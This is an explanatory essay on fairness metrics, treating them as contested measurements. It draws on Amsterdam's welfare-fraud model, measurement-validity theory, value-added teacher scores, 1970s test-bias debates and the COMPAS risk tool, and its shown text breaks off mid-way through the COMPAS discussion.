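# Fairness metrics as measurements of a contested idea: what bias measures capture and what fairness requires

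## What a fairness metric is and what it tries to measure

A fairness metric is a formula that produces a number comparing how a computer system treats different groups of people. The number is usually a gap, such as the difference between the percentages of men and women a hiring tool selects, or between the rates at which a fraud detector wrongly flags citizens and immigrants. Developers and public bodies use these numbers to check automated systems for bias, and they usually treat a gap near zero as a good sign. But people can still have good reasons to think a system with a gap of zero is unfair, because no single formula captures everything fairness means.

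Amsterdam faced this problem with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Officials wanted the model to be unbiased, so they had to define bias. They chose to compare wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in each group, because they thought the burden of needless investigation should fall evenly. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as applicants with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, and the two shares became almost equal. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," the project's manager recalled in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

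On a different measure, the share of flags that turned out to be mistaken, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown. So had the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not examined. And the Participation Council, an advisory committee that included benefits recipients, had an objection that did not concern gaps at all. As Pulitzer Center reports, the council wrote in 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. No reweighting of data could meet that objection. (Smart Check later failed the city's own test as well: in a live pilot in 2023 the bias came back in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women, and the city stopped the project.)

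Two groups can have equal selection rates even when they are treated differently. *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation of Fairlearn, a software toolkit for computing such metrics, borrows an example from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. A company selects applicants carefully from group A and carelessly from group B, but hires both at the same rate. More of its hires from B will be unqualified, and their poor results will look like evidence against B. The documentation warns that achieving equal selection rates "does not automatically mean" that a classifier is fair.

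### Constructs and their stand-ins

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) proposed that people who build and study computer systems adopt the terms social scientists have long used to distinguish an idea from its measurement. A construct is an abstract property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. An operationalisation is the procedure or formula that turns the construct into a number.

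Socioeconomic status, for example, is a person's social and economic position relative to others, and it can't be measured directly as height can. The simplest way to put a number on it is to use income, which assumes that status and income are the same thing and that the recorded income is correct. Both assumptions can fail. The first is wrong for a wealthy artist who earns little. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the second failed in the United Kingdom's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up the wages a claimant received over a rolling one-month period. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

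Income can still be a useful measure of status. The difference in pay between a chief executive and a barista roughly matches their difference in status, and researchers can test how far such a proxy can be trusted. But people go wrong when they forget that income is a proxy and treat it as status itself.

Fairness is also a construct, but a harder one, because people who argue about how to measure it often disagree about what it is. People who argue about how to measure socioeconomic status mostly agree on what it is. Jacobs and Wallach therefore class fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that it has several reasonable and sometimes conflicting understandings, so disputes about it are partly disputes about values. In the sense that the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the phrase in 1956, "essentially" means that people disagree about the core of the idea and not only its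 borderline cases. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, points out that people who share a general sense of fairness, justice or equality may still disagree about how to realise it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father leaves open which acts are unfair, and one of his children may later convince him that something he had thought fair was not. If he lays down a specific rule instead, he gives his own answer to what fairness is. A fairness metric is a rule of that kind. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes metrics as "choices, not objective facts" and says they carry assumptions about which errors matter and to whom.

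People who argue over fairness metrics may disagree about how to measure fairness or about what fairness means. Two analysts might agree that innocent people in every group should be equally unlikely to be accused, and differ only over how to calculate this. Their dispute is technical, and evidence can help settle it. But if one of them instead thinks that an accusation should be equally likely to be correct whoever is accused, they disagree about what fairness means, and a better formula will not reconcile them. Jacobs and Wallach worry that disagreements over values too often take place in mathematical language, which gives the people most affected little chance to take part.

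Some complaints of unfairness don't depend on how a system treats other people or groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a person may object that a system is inaccurate, that nobody can explain its result, or that a human should have made the decision. Some scholars would call these complaints about justice and reserve "fairness" for comparisons, but this is mostly a dispute about words. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) adds that formal metrics may also miss respectful treatment and the right to contest a decision.

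### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Many fairness metrics for yes/no predictions start from the same four counts. A tool either flags a person or does not, and the person either turns out to have the outcome in question (a fraudulent claim, a disease, a new arrest) or does not. True positives are flagged people who have the outcome, and false positives are flagged people who do not. False negatives are unflagged people who have the outcome, and true negatives are unflagged people who do not.

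The rates are fractions of these counts, and they differ mainly in whom they divide by:

- The **base rate** is the share of a whole group that has the outcome.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of people with the outcome whom it wrongly misses.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, or in other words how often a flag is right.
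- **Accuracy** is the share of all people whom the tool classifies correctly.

Now suppose that a tool screens 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, with the following results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
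| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| Accuracy | 800 of 1,000 = 80% | 920 of 1,000 = 92% |

In both groups, 80% of the people the tool flags have the outcome, and the tool misses 20% of the people who have it. But among people without the outcome, the tool wrongly flags 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

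A score is calibrated within groups when people who receive the same score have the outcome equally often in each group, whatever that score is. If the score is a percentage, it should also match that frequency, so that about 70 in every 100 people with a score of 70% have the outcome. The tool in the example gives only two scores, "flagged" and "not flagged". Flagged people have the outcome 80% of the time in both groups, as calibration requires. But among people who are not flagged, 100 of 500 (20%) have the outcome in A and 40 of 800 (5%) in B, so the tool is not calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a calibrated score with two values always has equally reliable flags. The example shows that a score can have equally reliable flags without being calibrated.

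### Whether the example is unfair

A critic of the tool can correctly point out that people in group A who lack the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B who lack it. A defender can use equally accurate figures to argue that the tool applies no looser standard to A, since its flags are just as reliable there and it misses the same proportion of true cases in both groups.

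It helps to see where the gap comes from. Writing p for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the two error rates and PPV for the positive predictive value, Chouldechova shows that the four are tied together:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In both groups the second factor is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and the third is 0.8, so their product is 0.2. The first factor is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 in group A and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 in group B. The false positive rates are therefore 20% and 5%, and the difference is due entirely to the base rates. The defender may take this to show that there is no bias. The critic may reply that blameless people in A face a higher false positive rate because of a base rate to which they contributed nothing. The formula does not settle this disagreement, and Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

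Closing the gap in false positive rates would not show that the tool is fair either. If the tool wrongly flagged another 120 people in group B, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20%. Nobody in group A would be better off, and only half the flags in group B would now be correct. Flagging people by coin toss would be arbitrary, yet it would also equalize the error rates, giving both groups false positive and false negative rates of 50% on average.

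Even the size and direction of a gap depend on the denominator. In the example, wrongly flagged people make up 20% of those without the outcome in group A and 5% in group B, but 20% of all flagged people in both groups. Amsterdam's chosen measure divides by the whole group, which gives 10% for A and 4% for B. With real data, the direction of the gap can reverse. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the city's first model wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so Dutch applicants fared worse by that measure.

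The table leaves out facts that would help in judging the case, such as what happens to a flagged person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extra false positives in one group seem unfair if a flag leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. The reason the base rates differ also seems to matter, at least to the people surveyed in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 85 participants to imagine a hospital's cancer-prediction system and two racial groups. A typical question gave the accuracy of a model trained on each group alone, say 88% and 78%, and sometimes how much data each group had. Participants then rated the fairness of three joint systems: one with 88% accuracy for both groups, one with 83% for both, and one that kept 88% and 78%.

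Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they were given no figures for those models. When the separate models differed, participants tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer, and Tong and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the causes of a gap shape such ratings. The evidence is modest, because the recruits came largely from university mailing lists and data-science groups. Some may also have rated what seemed technically realistic over what seemed just, since 88% for everyone would have left nobody worse off. No survey could establish what is fair, but this one suggests that people do not equate fairness with parity, whereas a reader who saw only the table would have to.

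All these rates require a classifier, a system that sorts people and whose decisions somebody can later compare with what happened. A language model produces text. If it writes stories in which every nurse is a woman, it has flagged nobody and there is no later event to check, so the four counts do not exist. Researchers instead run the model on prompts that test for stereotypes or group differences, and summarise the results in a single number called a bias score. Choosing what to test is again a value judgement. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) observes that affected communities can disagree about what fairness means, while evaluators decide ad hoc which concerns to measure, which risks creating a false sense of security. A language model can also be used as a classifier, as when an employer has it sort job applications into yes and no. Anyone with a record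 of which applicants were in fact suitable can then calculate the four counts.

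## How social science tests whether a measure captures its construct

A developer can calculate a false positive rate correctly and still not know whether it reveals anything about fairness. Political scientists have the same problem with democracy, which is also disputed and can't be observed directly. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides the measurement of such ideas into four levels so that researchers can see where a measure went wrong.

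The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is the explicit definition a researcher adopts, and systematisation is the step of choosing it. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results. These levels also describe Amsterdam's welfare model.

| Level | Democracy | Amsterdam's welfare model |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by democracy | Everything people mean by treating applicants fairly |
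| Systematised concept | For example, free elections in which every adult may vote | The burden of needless investigation falls evenly on different groups |
| Indicator | A procedure for rating countries' elections | Wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in each group |
| Score | Say, 5 out of 10 for Mexico in the 1990s | The gap between the groups' shares |

Construct validity is how well evidence and argument support treating a score as a measure of its construct. Adcock and Collier call it measurement validity. They consider a measure valid when people can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the researcher's own definition of the construct.

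Each step down the table can go wrong. A definition can leave out something that matters. In parts of Central and South America, civilian governments won reasonably free elections while the armed forces kept control of whole areas of policy. A definition based only on elections would count these countries as democracies, so some scholars also required that an elected government be able to govern.

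An indicator can also leave out part of a good definition. The sociologist Pamela Paxton found that several prominent scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but then scored countries on whether men could vote. An indicator can also capture something outside the definition. The political scientist Tatu Vanhanen measured political competition partly by the vote share of all parties except the largest, and critics argued that this figure describes a country's party system rather than political competition. Finally, scores can be systematically too high or too low for certain kinds of countries. Paxton and Kenneth Bollen concluded that one set of democracy ratings favoured Catholic countries and traditional monarchies.

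Someone who objects to Mexico's 5 may think that the definition was misapplied or that it was wrong to begin with. Adcock and Collier count a misapplied definition as a failure of measurement. They want scholars to argue about the definition itself separately, because a measure may be valid for one meaning of a concept and invalid for another. The Participation Council's objection to any use of an algorithm on Amsterdam's welfare applicants belongs in that separate argument.

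### The four levels applied to AI

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) applied the four levels to generative AI. Their main example is a team that wants to know how much text a language model produces that demeans social groups. The team first chooses which groups to consider, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then searches the research literature for patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and decides to count them. After making these decisions, it chooses who will count the patterns (linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers) and writes their instructions.

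Developers often skip the written definition and go straight from a loose idea to a test, as Wallach and colleagues say happened with two popular stereotype tests for language models. The choices about meaning are then left implicit in code and instructions that few outsiders can follow. With a written definition, a disabled person who has never trained a model can point out, for example, that its list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

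Unlike Adcock and Collier, Wallach and colleagues use the tests of validity to question the definition as well as the measurement procedure. This matters for fairness because people often disagree about its definition.

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* that evaluators need to define more than the concept. They describe a measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and they want evaluators to define the amount, the instances and the population as well. Suppose a company wants to know how often its search chatbot produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If it tests the chatbot on prompts from people who were trying to provoke bad answers, it will probably greatly overestimate the rate, because it has sampled the wrong population. The choice of instance matters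 too, since an annotator who sees only the chatbot's answer may judge it differently from one who also sees the question.

The bias reversed in Amsterdam's live pilot, which shows why the definition should include the population. A fairness score describes the people in the data, and anyone who applies it to next year's applicants is making a further assumption. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their scheme does not help an organisation decide what to measure or what decisions to base on the result.

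### Testing the scores of teachers

Jacobs and Wallach collected a wider set of checks from political science, education and psychology and applied them to automated systems. One of their examples is the value-added model, which many American school districts use to score teachers by changes in their students' test results.

A widely used version is the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS. For tests that students take in consecutive grades, it starts by assuming that every teacher is average and moves a teacher up or down as evidence accumulates. Leaving out measurement error, it represents a student's test result as

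result = average for that subject, grade and year + sum of (share of teaching time × teacher's effect)

where the sum covers the student's current and earlier teachers. Suppose the average is 60. Last year's teacher taught all the lessons and has an effect of +3, while this year's taught half of them and has an effect of +4. The predicted result is 60 + 3 + 2 = 65. The model works backwards from many real results to estimate the effects. A private tutor or a long illness has no term of its own, so its influence ends up either in random error or in some teacher's score.

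Jacobs and Wallach propose these checks. They stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a measure does not simply pass or fail.

| Check | Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measure give the same result again if the construct has not changed? | Repeated measurements |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | The judgement of people who know the cases |
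| Content validity: contestedness | Do people agree on what the construct is? | The meanings in use, and a statement of which one the measure adopts |
| Content validity: substantive | Does the measure include what is relevant and nothing else? | A comparison of its inputs with a theory of the construct |
| Content validity: structural | Does the measure combine its parts in the right way? | A comparison of the formula with how the parts are known to interact |
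| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Correlations with measures that researchers have already validated |
| Discriminant validity | Is it picking up some other construct? | Correlations with measures of other constructs |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related things that the measure leaves out? | Data on those things |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support what researchers already have reason to believe? | A fresh test of an established finding |
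| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | Effects on the people scored and on others |

Value-added scores are often unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with over 26 years' experience, from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Clifford scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A score can change because the construct itself has changed, but hardly any experienced teacher can have improved that much in a year. One case cannot show how common such swings are, but critics have made the same complaint about many value-added models, including EVAAS.

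An analyst could check a fairness metric's reliability by recalculating the gap between groups on a new batch of similar cases. The result will often change substantially when a group is small. If only 20 people in a group lack the outcome, one more wrongful flag raises the group's false positive rate by five percentage points. A stable gap may still be the wrong thing to measure, because a badly chosen formula can give the same misleading result every time.

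Clifford's scores also lack face validity, since few people could believe both of them. Plausibility is subjective, so researchers treat it as a minimum requirement and also look for other evidence. Some fairness metrics have difficulty meeting even this minimum, since a welfare office that decided cases by tossing coins would, on average, pass a test of equal error rates.

The scores have more serious problems with content validity. Jacobs and Wallach regard teacher effectiveness as a relatively uncontested construct, but this seems to overstate the agreement, since some parents care more about whether a teacher makes their child curious than whether the teacher raises marks. In any case, good teaching involves more than test results, so the scores are weak on substantive validity. They are probably weak on structural validity too, because a good algebra teacher may achieve less with students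 who never learned fractions, and a formula that only adds up teachers' effects cannot represent this.

The main worry about the substance of fairness metrics is how much they leave out. Most compare numbers within a single system and ignore the society around it. Jacobs and Wallach cite four understandings of equal opportunity discussed by the philosopher Richard Arneson, and they think such metrics could capture one or two at most. A metric that omits justice cannot fully measure any understanding of fairness that depends on it. Structural problems appear when an auditor merges several gaps into one figure. If one group faces a gap of 12 percentage points and two others face none, the average gap is 4 points, and a system might pass an audit based on that average even though one group fares badly.

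The next check is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, other teachers and students' parents. Either the score or the reviews were wrong, or they measured different things. Agreement would not have proved either one right, because two measures with the same flaw will agree, as two value-added models would if they used the same narrow test.

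Equally reliable flags and equal false positive rates reflect different ideas of fairness, so there is no reason to expect the two metrics to agree. Their disagreement is easy to misread because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, when two instruments use different definitions, it is hard to tell whether the definitions or the procedures explain a difference in results.

A measure may also pick up something other than its construct. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger found that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white students, poorer students, English learners and students in special education. Jacobs and Wallach discuss this finding under consequences, but it also suggests that the scores partly measure which students a school enrolls, much as a health-care model that used costs to measure need partly measured access to care. Better teachers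 may have chosen to work elsewhere, but Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the pattern reflects social bias and inequality. An analyst using a fairness metric would similarly want to know whether a gap in false positive rates reflects how the tool treats people or only a difference in base rates.

Testing predictive validity requires a related outcome of a different kind from the data used to build the measure, so accuracy on new data of the same kind is not enough. A value-added model might forecast next year's test results well, but that would be weak evidence that it measures teaching quality, because the model is built from test results. Better evidence would be that the students of highly rated teachers stay in education longer. For a fairness metric used on benefit decisions, the separate outcome might be how often each group's appeals succeed, although that also depends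 on who has the time and help to appeal.

Researchers can test a measure by checking whether it reproduces an established finding. In political science, for example, many scholars accept that democracies rarely fight one another. Zachary Elkins tested this with two measures of democracy, one that graded countries on a scale and one that only sorted them into democracies and non-democracies. The graded measure strongly supported the finding and the two-way measure did not, which counts in favour of the graded one. This method assumes that the finding is true, so the same result cannot also be evidence for it.

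Jacobs and Wallach doubt that scores as erratic as Clifford's could support many interesting hypotheses about teaching. Demographic parity is the criterion that each group is selected at the same rate. It gives poor support to even the simple hypothesis that a company that selects carefully from only one group is less fair than one that selects carefully from every group, because the gap in selection rates can be zero at both.

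The last step is to examine the consequences of using a measure. Many school districts used value-added scores to distribute resources and to decide which teachers kept their jobs, often without letting teachers contest the result. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated their scores and that teachers came under pressure to "teach to the test". They argue that people should not use a measurement in settings where it would compromise values they want to uphold. With fairness metrics, they worry that once somebody has labelled a system fair, others will adopt it without looking further.

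### Whether consequences are part of validity

Jacobs and Wallach credit the idea of consequential validity to Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, but Messick's position was narrower than theirs. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he rejected "consequential validity" as a separate category and treated consequences as one aspect of construct validity. In his view, whether harm made a test invalid depended on the source of the harm.

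If a science test uses needlessly difficult prose and students who read poorly lose places on a course as a result, Messick counts that harm against the test's validity, because the test is not meant to measure reading skill. This flaw is called construct-irrelevant variance. A test can also be too narrow and miss something that would have let students show what they know, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. But if students lose places because an accurate test shows that they know less science, Messick regards the result as a problem of social policy.

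One reason to consider consequences when judging validity is that people must interpret a score before they can use it. They label it with a word such as "effective" or "fair", which implies approval and invites action. For Messick, validity applies to this interpretation and the action it implies, so judging validity always involves values. Consequences can also change what a score means. Once teachers start drilling students for a test, a rise in scores is weaker evidence of learning than before, and a researcher who ignored how districts used the scores would miss this.

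Shepard (2016) adds that people always design a test for a purpose, so researchers should evaluate its validity for particular uses. Critics complain that this makes validation endless. Shepard answers with the testing theorist Michael Kane's approach, in which researchers set out the argument that leads from a score to a decision and investigate its most critical claims first.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define validity much more narrowly. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid in this sense because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. The thermometer remains valid even if an employer uses it to find out how hot a workshop can get before people faint. Whether the employer should be allowed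 to do this is a serious question, but the answer doesn't affect what the thermometer measures. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh say more simply that a test is valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute.

This smaller concept of validity makes it easier to say that a score is accurate but its use is indefensible. If one word covers both accuracy and use, opponents of a policy may attack a sound measurement because they dislike its consequences, and supporters may answer a moral objection with a correlation. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, therefore defend keeping politics and science apart. The smaller concept also gives researchers a definite task, which Borsboom and colleagues describe as studying how the attribute produces the scores instead of collecting correlations with other attributes.

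In practice, the two camps would probably reject many of the same measures. If differences in school intake rather than differences in teaching drive the teacher scores, Borsboom and colleagues could reject the scores without asking whether anyone had lost a job, and Messick could reject them for construct-irrelevant variance. The camps would disagree about a perfectly accurate score that did harm. Messick would want a validation study to examine the harm, even though it was a matter for policy, while Borsboom and colleagues would not treat the harm as a question of validity.

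Fairness metrics fit Borsboom's narrower definition of validity badly. To meet it, fairness would have to exist as an attribute of a system, and differences in fairness would have to cause differences in the metric. But a gap in error rates is calculated from counts of people, and it is at best unclear whether fairness is the kind of thing that could cause it. Someone who accepts the definition might therefore conclude that a gap in false positive rates measures only that gap. This view is defensible, but it doesn't help an official who calculated the gap to find out whether a system was fair.

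### When there is no agreed standard

Most of the checks compare a measure with something people trust, such as an established measure or an accepted finding. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels to use for this comparison. A researcher who studies teaching can at least ask principals and parents, whose answers will often overlap. Fairness is harder because two people who disagree about what it means will each reject the other's benchmark.

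Researchers in some traditions hold that nobody can establish a measure's content validity until there is a single understanding of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical, because people often need to measure things they disagree about. They require only that whoever proposes a measure state which understanding it is meant to capture.

A specific claim is easier to test. "The model is unbiased" is too vague, but researchers can examine the claim that "the burden of needless investigation falls evenly on applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities." They can check whether the records of wrongful flags are reliable, whether everyone in the group is the right denominator for a burden, and whether the result holds for new applicants. Critics can also see what the claim leaves out, such as full-time parents.

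But it does not settle which understanding to choose. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* proposes a more detailed form for the statement. An evaluator would specify the benefit or harm at stake, the characteristics that should not affect who receives it, and the characteristics that can justify different treatment. In Amsterdam, these might be a needless investigation, nationality, and signs of an error in the application, respectively. This form makes disagreements easier to locate, but people can still disagree about all three parts. Inviting more people into the discussion, as Wallach and colleagues recommend, is likely to bring out objections that developers would miss, but it may also bring out more disagreement, and somebody then has to decide whose view prevails.

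A narrow enough definition can also make validity trivial. If a company defines fairness as equal false positive rates, then the gap in those rates is a valid measure of fairness by definition, and establishing its validity teaches the company nothing. Messick warns against equating a score with its construct in this way. Adcock and Collier partly guard against this because they don't think researchers may define a concept however they like. The meanings already in use limit the plausible options, and a scholar who ignores them risks being dismissed or misunderstood. That limit would rule out defining fairness as quick processing of applications, but not as equal false positive rates or equally reliable flags, since both have serious defenders.

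Even if a technical report defines fairness carefully, an official can still announce that the system is fair, and most of the public will hear only the announcement.

### The same argument in the 1970s

Researchers in educational testing began proposing formulas for bias half a century ago. They had started paying more attention to bias after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, especially in tests that employers used. In 1968 Anne Cleary defined a test as fair if its scores predict later performance in the same way for every group. If students from one group did better at college than students from other groups with the same score, the test was biased against that group.

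Others proposed rules about who gets selected. Robert Thorndike suggested in 1971 that the number selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. Nancy Cole argued in 1973 that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection regardless of group. In the same year, Robert Linn discussed a rule under which selected people would be equally likely to succeed, whatever their group.

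These rules can conflict. Suppose a college has 100 applicants from the north, of whom 50 would succeed, and 100 from the south, of whom 20 would. It admits 50 northerners, 40 of whom succeed, and 20 southerners, 12 of whom succeed. This satisfies Thorndike's rule, because each region gets as many places as it has applicants who would succeed, but it violates Cole's, because 80% of the capable northerners get in and only 60% of the capable southerners do. The college could satisfy Cole's rule by admitting 30 southerners, if 16 of them would succeed. But the south would then have more places than Thorndike's rule allows, and only 53% of its admitted students would succeed, compared with 80% of the northerners, which breaks the rule Linn discussed.

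Richard Darlington argued in 1971 that any definition of test fairness involves a value decision, and in 1976 John Hunter and Frank Schmidt described the competing definitions as ethical positions. If they were right, no amount of data about applicants could prove one definition correct.

From the late 1970s, much of the field turned to a more empirical question: whether a particular test item was harder for one group than for another when people of similar estimated ability were compared. Large testing programmes now routinely make this comparison. It helps them find bad items, but it does not settle whether a college should follow Thorndike or Cole.

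## The value judgments built into each fairness criterion

Computer scientists still use two of the rules that testing experts argued over in the 1970s. They call Cole's rule equal opportunity and the rule Linn discussed predictive parity, and they have since added other criteria. Each criterion amounts to fairness only if certain things are true about the world and about what people owe one another.

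Five common criteria each require some quantity to be the same in every group. In the table, TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone | Whether the selected people are suitable |
| Equalised odds | FP / (FP + TN), and also FN / (FN + TP) | How reliable a flag is |
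| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | Errors about people without the outcome |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | Everyone the tool did not flag |
| Calibration within groups | The share of people with score s who have the outcome, which must equal s for every score | How well the scores tell people apart |

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed, compares people instead. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

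difference in how the system treats x and y ≤ difference between x and y

Two loan applicants who are almost alike must therefore have almost the same chance of a loan. The criterion ignores how groups fare overall.

### When satisfying a criterion would be fair

Demographic parity would be a fair rule for a college if applicants from the north and the south were equally able and a flawed exam made the southerners look weaker. It might also be fair if southerners really were less prepared, but only because their schools were worse, and the college thought applicants should not be disadvantaged by that. Without a premise like these, it is hard to see why the two groups' admission rates should match. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require it, but difficult to justify for predicting reoffending.

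Equal opportunity applies only to people who have the outcome, such as applicants who would repay a loan, and requires that the same share of them be selected in each group. Leben (2020) remarks in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* that the name works better when the outcome is something good, like being qualified for a job. The criterion amounts to fairness if selection is a benefit that people earn by being qualified, and if the records correctly show who was qualified.

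Philosophers often mean more than this by equality of opportunity. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) distinguishes a formal version, in which anyone may apply and the best qualified applicant gets the position, from John Rawls's fair version, in which people with the same native talent and willingness to use it have an equal chance. Rawls's version would require massive redistribution to make up for differences in the families people are born into. The metric takes people's qualifications as given, so a lender could satisfy it in a country where one group had never been allowed to attend school.

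Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people without the outcome. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain the appeal of a closely related condition: if harmless people in one group get higher risk scores than harmless people in another, they have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores". This reasoning assumes that a person's outcome is what justifies treating them differently. It also assumes that the outcome is recorded correctly, which is doubtful when the record is an arrest and the real concern is crime.

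Predictive parity makes sense to someone who has to act on a flag. If 80% of flags are correct in one group and 50% in another, the same flag is much weaker evidence against people in the second group, so an official who treats all flags alike will treat those people too harshly. The premise is that people who receive the same flag should be equally likely to deserve it.

A tool can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity and still be much less accurate for one group, as an invented parole example from Leben shows. The tool labels half of the white prisoners and half of the black prisoners high risk, and 90% of these labels are correct in both groups. But among the prisoners it labels low risk, 20 of 300 white prisoners (7%) and 50 of 100 black prisoners (50%) reoffend. It also wrongly labels as high risk 17% of the black prisoners who would not reoffend, compared with 10% of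 the white ones.

Checking calibration within groups would expose this tool, because calibration covers every score, not just the flags. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. But calibration is compatible with crude stereotyping. If half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome, a tool can give everyone in A a score of 50% and everyone in B a score of 20%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, although they use no information about anyone except their group. Calibration therefore amounts to fairness only if the tool also makes reasonable use of what distinguishes one person from another.

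Individual fairness depends almost entirely on how one measures the difference between two people. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income, but one spent three years out of work caring for a parent. A lender may regard the gap as a sign of risk or as irrelevant, and the formula is compatible with either view. Jacobs and Wallach therefore call similarity itself an essentially contested construct. They criticise Dwork and colleagues for writing that the measure might be the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", because this makes agreement sound easier to reach than it is. They add that other researchers have assumed that an accurate measure of each person's true quality already exists.

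### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe (now Equivant) developed it, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, begins with two arrests there. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 after she and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. Two years later, Borden had faced no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

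The journalists matched thousands of scores with court records because two cases cannot establish a pattern. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating any score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as the outcome. The percentages below come from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
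| Flagged but not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low risk. Because both kinds of error favoured white defendants, ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

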